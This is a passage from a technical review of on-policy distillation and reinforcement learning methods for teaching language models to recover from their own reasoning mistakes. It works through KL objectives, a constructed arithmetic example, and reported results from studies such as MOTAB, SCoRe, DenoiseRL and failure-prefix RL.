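2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each token after the same preceding text.
3. Each token earns a reward of log p_T − log p_S, where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for that token.
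4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative reward less probable.

Nobody has to check the answer, and the student doesn't have to finish the attempt. Each reward covers only its own token and doesn't account for how that token affects later ones.

This differs from copying traces in two ways, which the formulas make visible. The KL divergence between two distributions P and Q over the next token is

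$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Copying minimises the forward KL divergence in states s that the teacher reaches. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence in states that the student reaches:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{teacher}} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{student}} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

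Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher might write. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability instead, so it penalizes tokens the student is likely to write but the teacher is not.

In a constructed example, the text so far ends in "340 + 68 =" and three tokens remain: a sum, a linking word and another number. The two models differ in two states.

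| State | Next token | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| After "340 + 68 =" | 408 | 99% | 80% |
| | 398 | 1% | 20% |
| After "398" | wait | 60% | 10% |
| | so | 40% | 90% |

Elsewhere they agree completely. After 408, both write "so" and 92. After "398, so" both write 102, and after "398, wait" both write 408.

For the first token, the forward divergence is 0.99 ln(0.99/0.80) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.20) = 0.181. After the slip, 398, it is 0.751, but the teacher reaches that state only 1% of the time, so the off-policy objective is 0.181 + 0.01 × 0.751 = 0.189. The reverse divergences are 0.429 for the first token and 0.551 after the slip. The student reaches the state after the slip 20% of the time, so the on-policy objective is 0.429 + 0.20 × 0.551 = 0.539. That state contributes 4% of the off-policy total and 20% of the on-policy total.

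The student can write three different attempts, with these rewards:

| Attempt | How often the student writes it | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408, so, 92 | 80% | +0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 398, so, 102 | 18% | −3.00 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 398, wait, 408 | 2% | −3.00 | +1.79 | 0 |

In the last attempt, the teacher's scores penalise the error and reinforce its correction, whereas ordinary SFT and outcome-based RL would treat both the same way.

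But the student writes that attempt only 2% of the time. When it writes "398, so" instead, the update makes "so" less probable without indicating which token should replace it. Song and Zheng explain that the scores of the other tokens then rise in proportion to the probability they already have. With a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, a student that almost never expresses doubt about its sums would gain very little from this. *ErrOPD* (2026) calls this dependence the student-probability factor, and notes that objectives that supervise teacher-chosen tokens avoid it.

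### From DAgger to a standard training stage

DAgger already had the teacher respond to the student's states, but it stored the teacher's actions and retrained the student on all of them. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) studied the same idea for policies trained by RL and found that when the student trains on its own trajectories, it matches the teacher in more of the states it visits.

Two methods from 2023 brought the approach to language models. GKD (generalized knowledge distillation) lets a developer choose the source of the text and the divergence separately, for example by mixing teacher and student text or using forward KL on the student's attempts. MiniLLM minimises reverse KL over whole responses, so it also accounts for how a token affects later ones. In the example, it would also penalise the 398 for the bad "so" that tends to follow. Thinking Machines tried giving tokens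 credit for later rewards but saw no improvement.

The company's October 2025 article made the method widely known. Its student, Qwen3-8B-Base, reached 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts with traces from QwQ-32B. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts and four attempts at each, then raised its score to 70%.

Thinking Machines estimates that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On-policy distillation used about a ninth of the computation estimated for SFT if the teacher's traces already exist, or a thirtieth if somebody has to generate them. Nobody ran the larger SFT job, so the estimate extrapolates from a trend line. For RL, the article uses figures from the Qwen team, which spent 17,920 GPU hours on RL and 1,800 on distillation from a similar starting point. That comparison is more direct, but it leaves out the computation used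 to train the teacher, which had also gone through RL.

Several makers of large models have since adopted the method, often to combine specialist models into one. Xiaomi used it as the last of three post-training stages (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). NVIDIA applied it after RL to Nemotron 3.5 Super, but not to the related Lightning model, and saw some benchmark scores peak within a few steps and then fall (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes sending each prompt to one of the model's twelve teachers and using no other reward, on the grounds that the teachers had already learned from the rewards in their own RL. DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

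### When the teacher reads a flawed attempt

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, so the teacher has to score text it would not have written. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reversed exposure bias* and argues that after a serious error, the teacher's probabilities spread over so many tokens that they give the student no useful guidance.

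Their measurements are weaker than the argument. On attempts by a 4-billion-parameter student, the teacher consistently gave the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student did. That has to happen on average even with a perfect teacher, because the average of log p_S − log p_T over the student's samples is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. They also compared the teacher's predictions after its own text with its predictions after the student's, and found that the divergence grew with length. But the teacher's predictions would also diverge after two correct solutions in different words, since the solutions may have reached different steps at any given position.

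A better test is to have the teacher finish the student's attempts. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) did this with student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens at mathematics problems, cutting them at several points. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Attempts this long probably include many in which the student was already stuck, so the teacher's advantage may shrink less in ordinary attempts.

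Longer attempts also made training less stable. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, Li, Zuo and colleagues got the best results when they limited attempts to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training deteriorated late in the run. At the 15,000 limit, the student's predictions first became erratic at the end of its attempts, and the instability then spread towards the beginning.

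Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, reached a different diagnosis for agents. They chose the turns where an untrained student disagreed most with its teacher and had the teacher take over eight times from each. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the teacher succeeded in 44.2% of these takeovers, compared with 39.9% for the student from the same states. In ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, the figures were 27.5% and 18.6%. The teacher's advantage was modest, but it could clearly still succeed from some of the student's states.

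The teacher's scores let the student waste time. Taking another look around the room is a reasonable next move, so the teacher gives it a fair probability, even if the student has only a few turns left. Zhao and Yu showed the teacher one of its own successful takeovers of a student's attempt, which lowered the scores it gave to such delays, and then fine-tuned it to give the same scores without seeing the takeover. A 4-billion-parameter student trained with the fine-tuned teacher solved 81.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 65.8% for ordinary on-policy distillation. A teacher that can rescue an attempt therefore may not give token scores that teach the student to do the same.

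### Restarting from the last sound step

Wang and colleagues' remedy, MOTAB, keeps the teacher away from the mistake while still training the student on it.

The student writes a solution step by step, and the teacher checks each step against a *safety boundary*. A step's score V is the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities for its n tokens, and the boundary γ depends on the teacher's entropy 𝓗, a measure of how undecided it is about what comes next:

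$$V = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_T(y_i)\Big)^{1/n} \qquad\qquad \gamma = \gamma_0\, e^{-\alpha \mathcal{H}}$$

When the teacher allows many ways to continue, 𝓗 is large, so the boundary γ drops and the student has more freedom. The constants γ₀ and α set how strict the check is. If V falls below γ, MOTAB searches back through the attempt for the step where the score dropped most sharply, provided the step before it was still safe. It searches backward because some errors become visible only later.

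The teacher then writes a solution from the last sound state, so it never has to read the student's error. The training text joins the student's flawed attempt, a word such as "However", and the teacher's new solution. For instance, if the boundary flags "340 + 68 = 398", the teacher restarts after 17 × 4 = 68, and the student trains on "340 + 68 = 398. However, 340 + 68 = 408. 500 − 408 = 92." MOTAB thus turns the student's attempts into repair data, which the student trains on by SFT.

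The boundary can miss this kind of slip because the score averages over a whole step. Suppose the teacher gives the wrong number a probability of 1% and every other token 90%. In a four-token step, V is 0.29, just below the best-performing γ₀ of 0.3. In a ten-token step, V is 0.57, so the error goes undetected.

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of about 3% in reasoning performance. The baselines are mostly SFT and methods that replace a student's token or step as soon as the teacher assigns it a low probability. In a smaller test, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the baselines include on-policy distillation itself.

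| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.8% | 21.3% | 69.0% |
| DASD | 26.7% | 28.8% | 74.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 32.9% | 30.4% | 79.2% |
| MOTAB | 33.8% | 31.7% | 79.0% |

MOTAB and on-policy distillation perform about equally well. If reversed exposure bias did serious damage here, MOTAB, which avoids it, should have performed clearly better. MOTAB still has practical advantages, since it needs less memory and works when the teacher and student use different tokenizers.

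The student's flawed text and backtracking may both contribute to MOTAB's accuracy. With a different student and teacher, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 34.2% for the full method, 32.1% without the student's flawed text and 30.8% without backtracking. With eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, those drops amount to five and eight attempts out of 240.

DASD, the mixed method from Yan and colleagues, is simpler. In its final version, about 15,000 of the student's 50,000 answers exceeded the length limit, and the teacher rewrote each one from a random point in its second half. Filtering left 12,700 examples. Training on them raised scores on five benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

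In an earlier trial with 7,700 such examples, the AIME 2024 score stayed at 83.3% and the AIME 2025 score rose from 74.2% to 74.8%. When the researchers left the student's text out of the loss, the scores fell to 80.8% and 72.3%. Yan and colleagues take the drop as a sign that training on the student's own text is valuable. The drop also suggests that the benefit did not come mainly from learning the teacher's repairs, which were the same in both versions. Many of the examples may contain no repair, because the method selects attempts for their length and cuts them at random.

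### When the feedback makes a student worse

The most worrying failure for recovery occurs when the teacher can see a worked solution, which developers sometimes provide so that it can give better feedback. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, tested this on a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, which averaged 37.2% on three mathematics competitions before distillation. Ordinary on-policy distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher raised the average to 39.2%. The average fell to 35.0% when the same teacher could see the solution, and to 30.8% when the student's own starting model was the teacher and saw the solution.

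Where the student reconsidered its work, the ordinary teacher's scores supported words such as "wait", while the informed teacher's scores penalised them. The informed teacher already has the solution, so checking is of little use to it. Students trained by the informed teacher wrote fewer markers of verification and backtracking, even after accounting for their shorter answers, and lost the most accuracy when allowed to reason at length. The ordinary teacher's support for "wait" is some of the better evidence that on-policy distillation can encourage self-correction.

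A teacher can also undo what a student has learned from RL. Li, Zuo and colleagues took JustRL-1.5B, which was trained with RL from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student, and distilled it with that original student as the teacher. JustRL-1.5B lost almost exactly what it had gained from RL. Using DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student as the teacher had the same effect, even though that model scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. In other pairs, teachers with extra RL produced much larger gains than teachers from the student's own training pipeline. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that a teacher has to reason in a similar style to the student and have knowledge the student lacks. If the styles differ too much, a first round of SFT on the teacher's traces helps prepare the student for feedback.

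Yang, Zhang and colleagues (*Correcting or Continuing?*, 2026) asked whether a student can learn from the problems it finds hard. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems it solved at most three quarters of the time. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 did not improve and usually fell, even as its divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. They suggest that after a mistake, the teacher gives higher probability to text that continues the mistake naturally, as with the 102 in the example.

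They report declines in all eight configurations, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0078). But one of the eight used RL without a teacher, and another imitated reference solutions. The five matched configurations alone give p = 0.063. The untrained student's score also ranged from 40.0% to 46.7% on repeated tests, and a baseline that was high by chance would make several runs look like declines at once. The result is a reason for caution about training only on hard problems, though the mechanism is still a guess.

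Teacher feedback seems poorly suited to correcting mistakes that come from missing facts. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) reports synthetic tests in which students reached over 95% exact matches on new procedures but never got past about 30% when the answers depended on new facts. In the latter case, the student spread its guesses over candidates it could not tell apart.

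### Does the error now grow linearly?

DAgger improved the worst-case bound from εH² to uHε, changing its growth with the horizon H from quadratic to linear. For on-policy distillation, Song and Zheng say only that dependence on the horizon improves if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes and the student keeps its imitation error low in its own states.

The handover argument behind DAgger's bound makes these conditions explicit. Let κ be the average reverse KL divergence per token in the student's states, and let u again be the most that one token can change the expected cost if the teacher then takes over. Then

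$$J(\text{student}) - J(\text{teacher}) \le uH\sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. For a trace of 1,000 tokens with κ = 0.0002 and u = 0.005, the student fails at most 5 percentage points more often than the teacher. If u is 1 because the teacher cannot recover from some mistakes, the bound no longer limits how often the student fails.

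The growth is linear only if u and κ stay the same as traces get longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues' results cast doubt on both assumptions, since their teacher could rescue fewer of the long attempts and training on them became unstable. The method also doesn't guarantee a small κ. *Distilling Policy Distillation* shows that updates based on one token at a time don't follow the gradient of any single objective, and that combining them with task rewards can prevent training from converging.

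For most reasoning problems, where a trace gets a single right-or-wrong score, the worst-case bound for copying is already linear in H rather than quadratic. Feedback in the student's states can add the factor u to that bound.

A large benchmark gain may involve no improvement in recovery. The student in the three-token example gets the right sum 82% of the time, 80% directly and 2% by correcting itself. Its success rate would rise to 91% if training halved its slips to 10% and it still corrected one in ten, or if it slipped as often as before but learned to correct 55% of its slips. Only a test that starts from the 398 would distinguish these two cases.

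Some studies examine how the student behaves while generating an answer. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model's weights to under three bits each. After distillation on fixed text, 70% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems ended in repetitive loops. Training the model on its own attempts, with a teacher's scores and a reward for correct answers, cut this to 17% and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%. The reward may account for part of the change, and the model may have learned to avoid loops rather than to escape from them.

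## Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning

Unlike on-policy distillation, outcome-based RL needs no teacher and scores only the final answer. The score doesn't indicate how to correct a mistake, but training on it can reinforce corrections the model already makes occasionally.

### One group of eight attempts

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 500 − 17 × 24, and all eight get the correct partial products, 340 and 68. Four add these to get 408 and answer 92. Three get 398 and answer 102. One writes 398, then "wait", corrects the sum to 408 and answers 92. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29.

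Every token gets the score of its whole attempt. Adding up these scores shows roughly which way the update pushes each choice.

| Choice | Attempts that contain it | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 340 and 68 | All eight | 0 |
| 408 straight after "340 + 68 =" | Four right | +3.10 |
| 398 | Three wrong, one right | −3.10 |
| "so" after 398 | Three wrong | −3.87 |
| "wait" after 398 | One right | +0.77 |

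The update makes the model less likely to make the slip and more likely to correct it when it does. SFT on the eighth attempt would have made both the slip and the correction more likely.

"Wait" becomes more probable only because one attempt happened to include it. If the eighth attempt had also ended in 102, the update would have made "so" less probable after 398 without favouring "wait" over any other word. If half of all attempts contain a slip, 57% of groups of eight include a correction when the model corrects one slip in five, but only 4% do when it corrects one in a hundred.

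The model also gets less practice at recovery as it improves. If it slips in 2% of attempts and still corrects one slip in five, only 3% of groups of eight attempts contain a correction. In most groups, all eight answers are right, so the model learns nothing from them.

The score is also coarse, since a failed attempt may contain a lot of correct reasoning. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proposes finding the first error, rewarding the steps before it and penalising the incorrect continuation.

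### SCoRe and the second answer

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early comparison of SFT and RL for this purpose in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had a model answer a question and then asked it to fix any error in its answer, without saying whether there was one. All the training data came from the model itself. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems.

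| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on its successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe, their RL method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues give two reasons why SFT did so little. One is distribution shift. As SFT went on, the model got better at correcting a stored set of first answers but worse at correcting the new ones it was writing. The same problem appeared in programming. The SFT model trained on pairs repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, close to SCoRe's 60.6%. When the two models revised their own programs, SCoRe raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, while the SFT model's accuracy fell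 from 56.1% to 54.3%. SFT taught a repair skill that worked on another model's errors but not on the student's own, which is an unusually clear example of exposure bias.

The other reason is that the model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it almost unchanged. Training on its own attempts doesn't prevent this. Ordinary RL over both answers led to the same behavior, because a good first answer receives as much reward as a good correction on the training problems.

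SCoRe trains the model in two stages. In the first, the reward depends on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the untrained model so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus proportional to the change in correctness between them. The bonus is positive when the model corrects a wrong answer, negative when it spoils a right one, and zero when it repeats its answer. The gain from the second answer was 4.4 percentage points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage, and 2.6 without the bonus.

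Even so, most of the improvement in mathematics came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%, compared with a rise from 17% to 32% in programming. SCoRe shows that RL can teach correction when the reward specifically targets it, but not that RL teaches correction in general.

### Distillation against direct RL

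DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the same base model trained directly by RL for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0%. On programming problems, they scored 57.2% and 40.2% respectively. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that RL from scratch needs a capable base model. In early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Size isn't the only factor, though, since a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% after RL, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

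Better RL has since narrowed the gap a little. *DAPO* (2025) reached 50% on AIME 2024 from the same 32-billion-parameter base, in half as many steps. A plain version of the group-comparison algorithm reached only 30%. One of DAPO's improvements was to replace groups whose attempts all received the same reward with newly sampled ones.

But Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, reached 61.2% from that base by SFT on just 920 traces from DeepSeek's model, about 15% of which had wrong answers. The DAPO model scored 50.6% in their tests. They found that the base model rarely wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively", and that RL hardly increased their use, whereas the distilled model used them often. This fits the example of the eight attempts, since RL can't reinforce a habit that the model almost never samples. The words matter less than the behaviour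 behind them, since the distilled model's accuracy fell but remained comparable when Hu, Lu and colleagues prevented it from writing them.

The traces came from a much larger model that had acquired its habits partly through RL, so the comparison isn't evidence against RL itself. RL can also be applied after distillation, but the reported gains don't always replicate. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested RL-trained versions of DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student and found no meaningful improvement in most of them. The exception was DeepScaleR, one of the two RL models that, in Li and Goyal's test, returned to the original question more often than the DeepSeek student did.

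### Starting from the model's own wrong openings

If ordinary RL produces too few mistakes for a model to practise on, developers can supply them. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems that a model already solves almost every time. The group-comparison algorithm weights each problem in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where p is the model's success rate. This square root is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.22 for one it solves 95% of the time.

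They sampled 128 attempts by DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student at each of 7,500 mathematics problems, and kept the 2,147 problems with between one and seven failures. For each problem, they took one failed attempt, cut it at nine different points, and chose the opening from which the student succeeded about half the time. RL then started from that opening, with 16 continuations per problem. Chen and colleagues also had a student continue its own failed attempts, but their SFT used only the successful continuations, whereas RL also trains on the failed ones.

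RL on problems with wrong openings raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. RL on the same problems without those openings left it at 40.7%. RL on an equal number of new, medium-difficulty problems raised it to 44.0%, which is close enough to 44.5% to make that model a good comparison for error recovery.

To measure recovery, the researchers used 131 problems that every model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the opening of its own wrong solution and, separately, from the opening of a correct one. The table shows the share of right answers when models were given the first 30% of a solution.

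| Training | No opening | Wrong opening | Correct opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| RL on the same problems, no openings | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| RL on medium-difficulty problems | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| RL from wrong openings, chosen for 50% success | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| RL from wrong openings, cut at half length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

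Accuracy fell for all five models as the wrong opening got longer, but it fell more slowly for the two trained on such openings, and they stayed ahead at every length. The model trained on medium-difficulty problems was about as accurate as those two without an opening, but it recovered less well from a wrong one, losing 16.9 points, more than the starting model lost.

The last column shows that after a correct opening, the models trained on wrong openings did about five points worse than the starting model. If they had only become better at spotting errors, they should not have done worse there. They seem to have learned partly to rely less on earlier work, whether it is right or wrong.

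This test comes close to the ideal test of exposure bias, in which a student continues from its own mistakes on problems it can solve. However, the first 30% of a failed solution may contain no mistake, and each model continued from different failures. The results also cover only one small model and mathematics problems.

A comparison of two RL-trained models complicates the evidence from Li and Goyal. DeepScaleR and the model trained on medium-difficulty problems started from the same student, and those problems came from DeepScaleR's training set. DeepScaleR recovered from distractions 22 points more often than the student, but the medium-difficulty model became more vulnerable to its own wrong openings. The two RL runs differed in scale, but the contrast suggests that returning to the right question and escaping a wrong line of reasoning are separate skills.

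*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tests whether Qwen3-4B can recover when it continues its own failed AIME traces from different points. In the traces shown, its success rate was high when the trace was cut early, then dropped sharply at later cuts and stayed low.

### Starting from a weaker model's mistakes

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) took the wrong openings from incorrect solutions written by a different model, a weak one with 1.5 billion parameters. It used RL to train base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to continue from these openings. The reward still depended on the final answer, and the update excluded the inserted tokens.

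The method adjusts the length of the opening for each problem. If ρ is the share of the wrong solution that the model sees and a is the share of its 16 attempts that succeed, then after each step

$$\rho \leftarrow \rho + 0.2\,(a - 0.75)$$

with ρ kept between 0 and 0.5. If 14 attempts succeed, the opening grows by 2.5% of the solution's length. If only 8 succeed, it shrinks by 5%.

In one example, the task is to add up every possible number of students in a school, given that the number is between 150 and 200 and is one more than a multiple of six. The inserted text contains the false statement that 103 lies between 150 and 200, and it includes only two possible numbers, which add up to 392. The trained model starts again from the stated limits, finds all nine numbers and gets the right total, 1575.

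Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and one of general reasoning was as follows.

| Training | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 39.6% | 43.0% |
| RL from the weak model's correct openings | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| RL from the weak model's wrong openings | 42.2% | 44.9% |

Correct openings hurt performance, so the gain can't come from openings in general. But in a further test on the 4B model, openings of random tokens gave 40.5%, nearly the same as the 40.7% from wrong openings written by the model before RL. Part of the benefit may therefore come from disruption of any kind. The trained model's responses were also 1.89 times as long as those produced after ordinary RL, and the extra length alone may have helped.

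Xu, Xiao and colleagues tracked how wrong openings, fixed at 20% of a solution's length, affected accuracy during training. Openings from the model's own earlier version reduced accuracy by 14.9 points overall, but by only 2.2 between steps 1,000 and 1,200. Openings from the weak model reduced it by 6.9 points overall and 3.9 between those steps. The model soon learned to recover from its old mistakes, and further training on them then had little benefit. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that longer training on their first set of openings brought no further gain, but a new set drawn from the improved model raised the average from 44.5% to 45.0%. Xu, Xiao and colleagues did not test how their finished models' accuracy changes as a wrong opening lengthens, or whether those models make less use of a correct one.

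Researchers disagree about whose mistakes are best to train on. In *ReflectRL* (2026), high-quality failed attempts produced the largest gains from reflection, the model's own failures produced little gain, and a weak model's failures made results worse. In DenoiseRL, weak models' failures helped, possibly because the method shows the model at most half of each wrong solution and adapts the amount. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same failures.

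*Self-ReSET* (2026) also applies this design to safety training. It stores the model's own unsafe lines of reasoning, restarts RL from them, and rewards the model for returning to a safe answer.

### Unlearning wrong examples

RL can also repair the effects of bad training data, as *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* showed with a 1-billion-parameter model and school mathematics problems. The researchers identified six common types of error in the model's own failures and inserted them into correct solutions. They varied the error type, its place in the solution, the share of corrupted examples, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. Including a clean set, they had 361 configurations.

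After SFT alone, the model solved 43.61% of problems in at least one of two tries when the SFT examples were clean, and 13.80% when all of them were corrupted. RL on the original problems then raised accuracy to about 60%, regardless of how many SFT examples had been corrupted.

This is relearning during training, not recovery within one attempt, because the model stops writing errors such as 340 + 68 = 398 rather than correcting them after it writes them.

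The study's most surprising result is that SFT on just eight three-line examples with absurd sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the model's score after RL from 35.00% to 69.30%. False sums can't teach arithmetic, so the examples must have taught mainly the layout of an answer. With one try, RL from the best starting points beat RL without SFT by up to 39 points, but with 32 tries the lead was less than 10. So for this model, the starting point affected how reliably it solved problems much more than which problems it could solve at all.

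### Does RL only amplify what is already there?

A general objection to RL is that it only makes a model more reliable, without adding abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL-trained models did better than their base models at k = 1, but the base models did better when k was large. The base models could already sample the solutions that the RL models wrote. Distillation, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

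A hypothetical example shows how both halves of the finding can be true. A base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, RL raises the average success rate from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both at least once, while the RL model solves only A.

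The objection that RL adds no new abilities is less serious for recovery, because a student in use usually gets one attempt. Raising its chance of correcting a slip from 2% to 60% would be a large improvement even if it could already make the correction. The objection matters more to whether RL is necessary. If a model can already make the correction, a method that takes less compute may bring it out, and in Tsui's tests the single word "Wait" often did.

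Large values of k can also exaggerate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. And the result may depend on how long the RL runs. Kim and colleagues cite ProRL, in which many more updates improved pass@k as well as single-attempt accuracy, and BroRL, which made further gains with hundreds of attempts per problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

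### Better first answers or better corrections?

Another objection is that most apparent self-correction in a trace corrects nothing. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every place where a model stated a possible answer. They defined reflection as the text after the first such answer. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

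They also compared two models before and after RL.

| Model | Gain in first-answer accuracy | Gain from reflection |
|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1-RL-7B | +7.7 points | +0.1 points |
| MiroMind-M1-RL-32B | +4.6 points | +0.3 points |

SFT did no better. Students corrected a wrong answer about 4% to 6% of the time, even as the researchers raised the share of training traces containing a corrected wrong answer from 0% to 100%.

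These figures don't separately count corrections made before the first answer. A model that writes "398, wait, 408" and then 92 gets its first answer right, so the correction counts towards the first column. Some of the 7.7 points could therefore come from better recovery in the middle of a trace.

The low rate of changed answers also partly reflects how often the first answer is right. Qwen3-8B scored 84.7% with its full reasoning and 80.9% when the researchers stopped it at its first answer. Continuing therefore corrected, on balance, about a fifth of the wrong first answers.

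A formula from *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) helps explain why RL often favours first answers. Let a be the accuracy of the first answer, ρ the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs, and δ the share of right ones that it spoils. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)\,a$$

Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time (a = 0.8), and it then corrects 20% of its wrong answers (ρ = 0.2) and changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones (δ = 0.01). Raising first-answer accuracy by one point adds 0.79 points to final accuracy, but raising the repair rate by one point adds only 0.2. Each point of repair rate adds 1 − a points, so repair helps more when first answers are often wrong. Training can create these conditions artificially by starting the model from wrong openings or, as SCoRe does, by keeping its first answers from improving.

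The newest results are mixed on whether RL improves error recovery. In October 2026, *Confident First, Reflective Second* reported the opposite of the MiroMind pattern in models that answer questions about videos. Outcome-based RL left first-answer accuracy flat but changed reflection from harmful to helpful. In the same month, *ReflectPO* (2026) found that a standard RL method reduced the errors of a Qwen3-8B agent but left its recovery rates largely unchanged. With the paper's own method, which uses reflection to guide training, the share of erroneous steps that the agent recovered from was 2.49 points higher than with standard RL.

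Another approach is to reward the reflection itself. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) gives a reflection credit for proposing a fix only if it first judges the previous step correctly, without flagging a false error or missing a real one. When training rewards only the final answer, a "wait" that checks nothing gets the same reward as a real correction if the answer is right.

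## Recovery in tasks with many actions

A model that makes a reasoning mistake can correct it by writing more text. An *agent*, a model that acts on something outside itself, may also have to undo what it did. *PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to heat an egg in a simulated house but picks up a tomato. Before training, the agent put the tomato in the microwave and never found the egg. After training, it put the tomato aside, took the egg and finished the task.

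A wrong action also changes what the agent observes next, and some actions can't be undone. Most tasks limit the number of turns, so even a successful repair may leave too few turns to finish. However, an error message or a failed test can reveal a mistake.

### Better actions after a mistake

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether RL improves an agent at every step or mainly after mistakes. They used outcome-based RL to train 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on multi-turn tasks. In two of these tasks, single actions can be scored reliably. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole, and a program can calculate the value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits code, sees its results on a set of tests and revises it, so each submission has a pass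 rate.

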